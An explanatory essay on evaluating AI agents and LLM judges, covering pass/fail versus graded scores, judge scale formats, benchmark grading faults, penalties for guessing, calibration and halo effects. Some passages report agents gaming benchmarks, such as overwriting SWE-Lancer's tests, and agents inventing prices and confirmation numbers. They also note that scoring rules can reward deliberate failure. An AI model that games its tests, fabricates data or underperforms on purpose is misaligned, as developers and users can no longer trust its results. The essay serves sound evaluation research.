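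Psychologists and medical statisticians have studied what researchers lose by turning a continuous measure into two groups. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) examines the effect of splitting a measure, such as a personality score, at its median before correlating it with another measure. If both measures follow bell curves, the split multiplies their correlation by 0.798. The variation they share, which is the square of the correlation, falls to 0.798² = 0.637 of its original value.

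A median split is said to keep about 64% of the information. In one example from MacCallum and colleagues, a study of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.40 had 84% power. Splitting the scores reduced its power to 63%, the same as it would have had with full scores from only 32 people.

Converting a scale to pass/fail loses more information the further the pass mark is from the middle of the scores. By MacCallum and colleagues' formula, a pass mark that only 5% of cases reach keeps about 22% of the variation the scale shares with another measure. In a small study, chance can hide this loss. In their simulations with 50 people and a true correlation of 0.10, splitting the measure made the observed correlation stronger in 41% of samples. A small experiment in which pass/fail beats a scale is therefore weak evidence that pass/fail is more informative.

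MacCallum and colleagues mostly consider splitting a predictor, whereas an agent's score is an outcome. The loss from splitting an outcome is similar. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* considers medical trials that count how many patients pass a threshold instead of comparing average improvement. Even with the best threshold, such a trial needs about 60% more patients to detect the same effect.

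These results suggest that the saving from 1,470 runs to 390 is optimistic. Suppose the quality of each agent's runs follows a bell curve of the same width, and a run passes if its quality is above a fixed mark. Pass rates of 60% and 65% then put the agents' averages 0.13 standard deviations apart, and even a test that recorded quality perfectly would need about 900 runs of each agent. The 390-run example assumed a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, so its scale was not only finer but also separated the agents more clearly.

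A tester who wants to report a pass rate can still collect scalar scores. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a method for estimating the share of patients who respond to treatment that uses the measurements behind each patient's classification. The gain in statistical power was equivalent to increasing the sample by more than 30%.

A binary score loses no information when the thing being measured has only two states. The shop's database either contains a $40 refund or it doesn't, so a mark out of 100 would only add room for error. How well the agent explained the refund is a matter of degree, so reducing it to pass or fail discards information.

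### How many levels a judge really uses

Judges scoring from 0 to 100 use some of the 101 possible marks far more than others. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the scores in a common use of LLM judges, picking good answers for training another model.

They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, mostly four answers per prompt, from a public collection in which GPT-4 had already scored each answer. Three judge models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron series, then scored every answer in five formats:

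- accept or reject;
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a mark from 0 to 100;
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt;
- a tournament in which the judge compared every pair of answers to the prompt.

The three formats that scored answers one at a time used the same instructions apart from the final line asking for the score.

The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 marks, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Four marks (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of the DeepSeek judge's scores. To account for this, Gondara and colleagues calculated the effective number of levels, meaning the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties:

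effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random answers get the same score)

For example, a judge that gives 85 to half the answers, 75 to a quarter and 45 to a quarter has a tie probability of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Its three marks are equivalent to 1/0.375, or about 2.7, equally used levels. The table gives the range over the three judges.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Judge's pick was also GPT-4's top answer |
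|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Fixed comparison | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

An entropy-based version of the calculation gives the 0–100 scale 9 to 12 effective levels, so the overall range is 7 to 12. In either version, the scale has two to three times as many effective levels as the 1–5 scale, although it has twenty times as many marks. Still, the 0–100 scale matched GPT-4's top choice most often for all three judges. Picking an answer at random would have matched that choice 36% of the time.

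When the judge could only accept or reject answers, for most prompts it either accepted several or rejected them all, and the choice among them was then random. The tournament produced the most levels and the fewest ties, but many of its distinctions reflected the order of the answers rather than their quality. When the Nemotron judge compared an answer with itself, it declared a tie only 42% of the time and strongly favoured the copy shown first. In tournaments among four answers, it picked the first one listed 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

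Gondara and colleagues also found that a common correlation measure can hide the problem with ties. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair, adding 1 for each pair in the same order, subtracting 1 for each pair in opposite orders, and adding nothing for a tie. One version, tau-a, divides the total by the number of pairs, while another, tau-b, divides by a smaller number when there are ties.

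Suppose the reference ranking is A, B, C, and a binary judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is tied. Tau-a is 2/3 = 0.67, while tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. Yet someone using these verdicts to find the best answer will pick A only half the time. For the DeepSeek judge, tau-a and tau-b ranked the formats in opposite orders.

| Format (DeepSeek judge) | Tau-b | Tau-a |
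|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 |
| 1–5 | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| 0–100 | 0.515 | 0.384 |

The binary format also ranked first under tau-b for the Nemotron judge and second for the Qwen judge. Testers who need to choose among answers should therefore use a measure that counts ties as failures to choose.

The finer formats did not clearly produce better models. Gondara and colleagues used the DeepSeek judge's scores to select training data, trained 66 copies of a small model on different selections, and had four other judges compare the models on 300 new prompts. Data selected using the scores generally produced better models than randomly selected data, but no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges.

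This doesn't show that the formats are equally good. Models trained on data selected with binary scores did worse than those trained on data selected with the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, and worse than those using the 0–100 scale in 11 of 12. But the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 points, and most of the gaps were smaller than that. The formats also selected very different data. When Gondara and colleagues kept the top tenth, the selections overlapped by only 2% on average. Many different selections may have been good enough for training.

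The study used GPT-4's scores as its reference instead of human judgements, and it covered single answers, not agents' runs. Its results on ties are still relevant to anyone who uses a judge to choose the best of several runs.

### Getting a finer score from a coarse question

Before a language model writes a mark, it calculates a probability for each possible mark. Gondara and colleagues kept only the most likely mark, as most developers do. Probability-weighted judging averages all the possible marks, weighting each by its probability.

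| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely mark | Weighted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Run B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The two runs tie under the usual method, but A scores higher when the marks are weighted. Weighting also turns a yes/no question into a scale, because a 90% probability of "pass" scores higher than a 60% probability.

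*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested this on pairs of agent runs, one correct and one incorrect. The ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 repeated scores reduced this to 5.5%, and probability weighting eliminated ties. Giving the judge more levels, up to 20, raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. More levels can be useful even when a judge would rarely write most of them.

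A weighted verdict measures the judge's confidence, which doesn't always match the quality of the run. A judge may be equally certain that two runs failed, even if one missed a single criterion and the other missed them all. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Miller recommends using these probabilities in tests where a model answers immediately, but advises repeated sampling where it has to reason first.

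### What repeated pass/fail runs reveal

Repeating a task turns its binary scores into a scale. Ten runs give a pass rate with 11 possible values, from 0% to 100%. Repetition also makes the average over many tasks more precise. In Miller's example with evenly spread pass rates, using two runs per task instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, and using four reduces it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks.

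Two measures summarise repeated runs in opposite ways. **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 75% of runs, its chance of at least one success in three runs (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³ = 98%, and its chance of succeeding on all three (pass^3) is 0.75³ = 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, such as when a programmer can test several solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k suits a customer-service agent, which has to get every customer's refund right.

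These measures can distinguish between agents with the same average pass rate, such as one that has a 75% chance of passing each task and one that always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Agent | Single run | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always passes 75% of tasks, never the others | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first agent could probably do nearly all the tasks if it were more reliable. The second needs new abilities for a quarter of them, but a developer who knows which tasks those are can trust it with the rest. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, however many tasks there are. For the same reason, a tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Cubing the second agent's overall pass rate would wrongly give 42%.

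*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) on pass^4 for each family, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Their pass@4 was 100%, so they could answer at least one question in every family, but not consistently.

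Repetition alone would produce much of that drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. Raising a pass rate to the fourth power also magnifies measurement errors. Near 97%, a one-point error in the single-try rate becomes an error of almost four points. Not all of the wider spread among the top models is therefore extra information.

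Models also fail these questions more often than they fail simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. But the calculation matters for any long chain of easy steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 20 independent steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Repeated pass/fail runs show how often an agent succeeds, but not how close it comes when it fails. Ten failures out of ten look the same whether the agent missed one requirement each time or never started the task.

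## What does a pass or fail verdict miss?

A pass/fail verdict can be consistent and still misjudge the work. Tests of agents fail some good runs and pass some that achieved nothing or that broke important rules on the way to the right outcome. Most also give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, which rewards guessing. Better tests can fix much of this while keeping the pass/fail format, but removing the reward for guessing requires a score with at least three levels.

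### Good runs that fail

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, and the benchmark's developers explain why in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching to a new scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), Anthropic's Claude Code, raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

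The grader accepted answers within a range that the developers had calculated from three of their own runs. When the three runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so even a rounding difference counted as an error. Some task descriptions were also vague enough that a reasonable reading led to an answer the grader rejected. The developers marked eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand, and dropped a ninth because its data was no longer online. The failure rate fell from 22% to 5%, so about three-quarters of the failures under the new scaffold came from flaws in the benchmark.

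Few people noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%. If a grader rejects 10% of correct work, an agent that can do 20% of the tasks scores 18%, and only 2 of its 82 failures per 100 tasks are grading errors. With the same grader, an agent that can do 95% scores 85.5%, and about two-thirds of its failures are grading errors.

It isn't always clear whether a failing verdict is wrong. In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline doesn't allow this, so the agent is supposed to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight, because any passenger could pay for an upgrade and passengers in better cabins could change their flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

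Anthropic calls the solution legitimate. But according to its technical report on the model, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour stopped when testers made clear that the policy was meant to rule out every way of making a change. Whether the model deserved to pass depends on what the airline wanted, which the original wording left unclear.

Other tests penalise agents for following instructions. Anthropic describes some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions asked agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that ignored the stated target did better than models that aimed for it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some answer keys in τ-bench broke the benchmark's own rules. In one, the agent was expected to exchange a product for the identical product, although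 the shop's policy required a different option. In another, it was expected to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight without first making the change or cancellation that the airline required.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, lists known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The best accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on the 26 without listed faults, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

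Coding benchmarks have similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent passes if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes a set of tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Useful Machines, a website that reported the results, 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

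In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, and withdrew the recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while five software engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30% of the benchmark. The faults fell into four main groups:

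- tests that demand details of the code that the task never mentions;
- descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce;
- descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour;
- tests that check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

The best models still pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Some of those passes are probably incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. In others, the model may have met an unstated requirement by luck, or because it had seen the original solution during training.

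### Runs that pass without doing the task

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a strong model struggled to solve, so it was likely to find mostly false fails. To find false passes, someone has to recheck the successes or try to pass without doing the work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of the ten, the grader's verdict did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, such as tasks with shortcuts or tasks that no agent could complete.

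| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | Passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer (paid coding jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | Score about 31 points too high |
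| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | Score 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | Score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench result comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replies passes these tasks. Such an agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that completed half of the possible tasks and did nothing on the rest would score 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 69%. In the shop tasks, only 6% of requests are impossible, so the same behaviour would score 53%.

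Even a low rate of false passes can change a ranking, because the best agents often have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 places on the benchmark's leaderboard wrong. An agent in training may learn to exploit tests that accept incorrect work, but such tests also inflate the scores of agents that don't try to cheat.

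Developers have repaired some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues worked on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One of its checks treated the command SLEEP in a database log as evidence of a successful attack, even if the database had never executed it. This had inflated scores by 32.5 points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve scientific models, follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist. It uses a separate agent to calculate scores on data that the tested agent never sees, and another to look for signs of cheating.

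Sierra, which maintains Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, added corrections from outside audits to its 2026 version, τ³-bench. Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools, counts more than 75 task fixes, including corrected answer keys, clearer instructions and the removal of impossible constraints. These fixes make many verdicts fairer, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a silent agent from passing a task where the right action is to change nothing. A benchmark developer could also require the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing, or publish the score of a do-nothing agent next to the others.

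### Passes that hide bad work

An agent can also reach the right outcome in a way that its employer would never accept. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested how often this happens in τ-bench. They ran agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. For every run, GPT-5 also acted as the judge and answered six yes/no questions: whether the agent

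- followed the company's policy;
- described that policy correctly;
- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A run passed the stricter test only if it passed τ-bench and met all six criteria.

| Model | Shop: τ-bench pass | Shop: stricter pass | Airline: τ-bench pass | Airline: stricter pass |
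|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. Mistral ranked above Kimi on shop tasks under the ordinary test but below it under the stricter one. Mistral often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, while most of Kimi's violations involved breaking or misdescribing policy. The stricter test also made the agents look much less reliable. GPT-5 passed all four runs on 58% of shop tasks under the ordinary test but only 24% under the stricter one.

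Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that passed τ-bench but failed the stricter test, and confirmed that 94% to 95% of them contained real violations, so the judge's false alarms explain little of the gap. Their check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, graded its own runs as well as those of competing models. The stricter test also treats every violation as equally serious.

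Many violations are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found that agents built on a Claude model often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. This made up 449 of the 723 recorded violations and occurred in 128 of 140 runs. In 11 other cases, an agent added up prices itself instead of using the required calculator. Neither violation is as serious as inventing a confirmation number, but a rule that fails a run for any violation treats them all alike. CXBench's process grade has the same weakness.

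Checking that an agent followed the rules is also different from checking that it followed a set sequence of steps. A shop has good reason to fail an agent that skips an identity check, but Anthropic warns that a grader requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls will reject valid solutions its designers didn't anticipate.

Programmers often find hidden problems in software when they review each other's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the verdicts of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They said whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) and, if not, why.

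METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the test score was on average 24 points above the adjusted acceptance rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others did not fix the problem or broke something else.

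Besides deciding whether to accept each patch, the maintainers rated how close it was to being ready to merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Many of the human patches they rejected were probably close to acceptable, which the yes/no decisions didn't show. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions remained when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a pass, so it doesn't depend on the threshold maintainers used.

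METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer normally gets feedback and revises the patch. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but this trend largely disappeared when only the best model of each period counted.

Newer models still produce code that passes some tests and fails others. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard covers a benchmark in which agents extend one program over a series of checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra passes the core tests at 69% of checkpoints, but passes all of a checkpoint's own tests at only 32%. Orlanski, who has published earlier results on the benchmark, calls this second figure the isolated pass rate. Under the strictest rule, the figure is 16%. All three are pass/fail scores for the same code,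 so "the agent passed" means little unless the reader knows which tests it had to pass.

### Why pass/fail rewards guessing

Most pass/fail tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If an agent thinks its answer has a 10% chance of being right, it can expect 0.1 points for answering and none for admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing therefore raises its expected score whenever there is any chance of success. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used benchmarks that grade this way, including SWE-bench and MATH.

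In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model in advance how many. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If the developer wants the agent to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty has to be

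c = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An agent with 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should say "I don't know". With 80% confidence, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but by their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while agent B gets 62 right, 3 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 35. Under pass/fail, A wins by 70 to 62. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and B scores 62 − 9 = 53. The pass/fail ranking suits someone who can easily check every answer, and the penalized ranking suits someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

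The same change affects training. In the example below, an agent attempts a question four times, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages.

| Run | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −3 | −1.67 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.33 |

Pass/fail training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes "I don't know" more likely and wrong answers much less likely. If three runs are wrong and one says "I don't know", the model learns nothing from pass/fail training because all four rewards are 0. With the penalty, the "I don't know" run still gets a higher reward than the other three.

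*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the rule, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The threshold is the same, and so are GRPO's advantages for a fixed t, because the algorithm removes the scale of the rewards. According to the paper, such a rule encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure but doesn't ensure that its confidence is accurate. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80%, when the true figure is 60%, will answer and lose 0.6 points on average under the penalty of 3.

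A model whose stated confidence matches its success rate is said to be well calibrated. When it claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. Damani and colleagues trained models for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their models gave an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earned the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))²

The squared term is called the Brier score. With a stated confidence of q, a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected score is 0.20 if it states 100% confidence, 0.36 if it states 60%, and 0 if it states 0%. In general, the expected score is highest when q equals p, the model's actual chance of being right, and that score is p². The scoring therefore rewards a model both for reporting its confidence accurately and for being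 right more often.

Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can still make deliberate failure attractive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can have this effect. At a 50% chance of success, a model that reports its confidence honestly would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. With the Brier score, honest effort would average 0.25 at the same odds.

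Damani and colleagues report that ordinary pass/fail training made calibration worse, while their method improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on types of question not seen in training. Stated confidence is also more flexible than a fixed penalty, because each user can choose a confidence threshold afterwards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) later tested a reward for "I don't know" on mathematics problems and other questions. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

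These experiments used questions with short answers. An agent's equivalent of "I don't know" may be to transfer a customer to a human, and the right penalty then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly refunding $40 does much less harm than wrongly cancelling a flight.

### Is the format to blame?

A defender of pass/fail can reply that most of these faults lie in the test. If an agent can replace SWE-Lancer's tests with ones that always pass, it can get full marks whether the score is pass/fail or the share of tests passed. If the answer key for an exchange names the wrong product, partial credit rewards agents for getting closer to that product.

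Errors in the answer key also distort calibration scores, which depend on knowing which runs succeeded. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key marks its correct run as a failure. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the top-ranked agent scores 0.93 for calibration on *τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 0.71 on *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

The reply also applies to many passes that hide bad work. Cao and colleagues' stricter test is itself pass/fail, as is a maintainer's decision to merge a patch. Both look at more of the work than the original tests did, so they catch problems those tests missed. Separate marks would show a developer what to fix, but the stricter verdict alone is enough to keep a bad run from counting as a success. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that takes this approach, with maintainers defining what they would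 merge. The company reports that the benchmark's false-pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

However, a sound test is hard to build. People had already reviewed all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found the faults described above. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found many errors in a database benchmark whose developers had used independent annotators and an expert review. Reviewers looking for faulty tasks also make mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found coding tasks that reviewers had labelled clear even though essential information was behind a web link the model could not open.

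No repair to a pass/fail test can remove the incentive to guess, because two scores can't rank three results: a correct answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer. If "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, an agent should always guess. If it scores 1, the same as a correct answer, an agent should never risk answering. The exception is a task that the tester knows to be impossible, where declining is the correct answer and can count as a pass.

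## Do separate criteria measure separate things?

Scores on five criteria usually contain less information than five independent measurements would. Runs that go well tend to go well in several respects, and a grader's overall impression can raise or lower every mark. In one well-known benchmark, LLM judges' marks on different criteria were so closely related that averaging them would be little better than using one. Separate marks can still be useful because they may differ on the runs a developer most needs to find.

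### How much correlated criteria add

Suppose the marks on k criteria vary equally and any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average then has (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single mark. With unrelated criteria it would be 1/k, so the correlated set is worth

effective number of criteria = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five criteria correlated at 0.9 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.1 unrelated ones. At 0.3, they are worth 2.3.

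| Average correlation | 5 criteria | 12 criteria | Any number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

The formula gives the precision of an average but doesn't explain why the marks are correlated. If good runs really are good in most respects, the average is a reliable measure of general quality. If the grader's impression of a run has affected all the marks, averaging can't remove the error, because every mark contains it.

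A low effective number also doesn't mean the criteria are interchangeable. Suppose that in 1,000 refund runs, the agent checks the customer's identity and pays the right amount in 890, does neither in 100, and pays the right amount without the check in 10. The two marks have a correlation of 0.95, so the effective number of criteria is 1.03. But a developer who dropped the identity mark would miss the 10 runs in which the agent may have paid a stranger.

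*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found a similar pattern in 210 attempts at consulting tasks, each marked on five criteria. Even the least related pair, factual accuracy and presentation, had a correlation of 0.45. The effective number of criteria is therefore at most 1.8, though the paper estimates that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject an attempt, but three did so mainly by blocking particular attempts near the pass mark.

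People's judgements on different criteria sometimes conflict. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred different answers on different criteria, which a single verdict would not show.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how people who rate others on separate qualities tend to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and how this feeling influences every rating. He called this the halo effect. A grader who likes an agent's polite messages may be too ready to believe that it also checked the customer's identity. One bad trait can likewise lower all the marks.

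In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined whether separate criteria measure separate things in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four LLM judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In a single reply, each judge marked correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. If every pair were correlated at 0.93, the five marks would be equivalent to 1.06 independent criteria.

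Some of that correlation is probably real. The models ranged from a version of GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model whose answers were probably poor in every respect. Almost any criteria look closely related when the work ranges from very good to very bad. A developer comparing two strong agents might find much lower correlations.

The judges' overall verdicts also didn't fully follow from their own marks. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each verdict from the five marks, and their best formula left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained when the judge reasoned first and as much as 90% when it didn't. Failed gradings may account for part of the DeepSeek figures, because in 13% to 17% of that judge's gradings in these comparisons, Feuer and colleagues couldn't extract a mark and recorded "no preference" instead.

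Human scores help show how much of the correlation between an LLM judge's scores is unusual. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary were more closely correlated than human scores were. In some cases, GPT-3.5's scores for one quality matched human scores for a clearly different quality better than they matched human scores for the same quality.

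Newer judges look less unusual. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. To separate halo from real quality, Sunkavalli statistically adjusted for each essay's overall standard and each judge's severity, then measured the remaining correlation among the five marks. This correlation averaged 0.26 across judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

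When Sunkavalli had the LLM judges mark the same English essays as trained human raters, the judges showed less halo than the people. They had at first appeared to show as much or more, because the human raters had remaining correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. But that first comparison involved different languages and criteria for the judges and the people.

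| English essays | Typical (median) LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose sharply in the second analysis because Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to people and LLM judges together. A measure that changes this much with the method can't settle whether people or LLM judges show more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open. The experiment shows that a high correlation between an LLM judge's marks doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person.

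A more direct test would be to edit only one thing in a run, for example by deleting the identity check, and see which marks change. If the mark for tone also falls, the grader is letting one criterion affect another.

### Judging criteria one at a time

A developer can try to prevent halo by sending the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that it can't offset a failure on one with a success on another. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, does this with 15 yes/no criteria per task.

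Asking for each criterion's mark in a separate request makes the marks more distinct. On the Brazilian essays, this cut the median remaining correlation across six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six.

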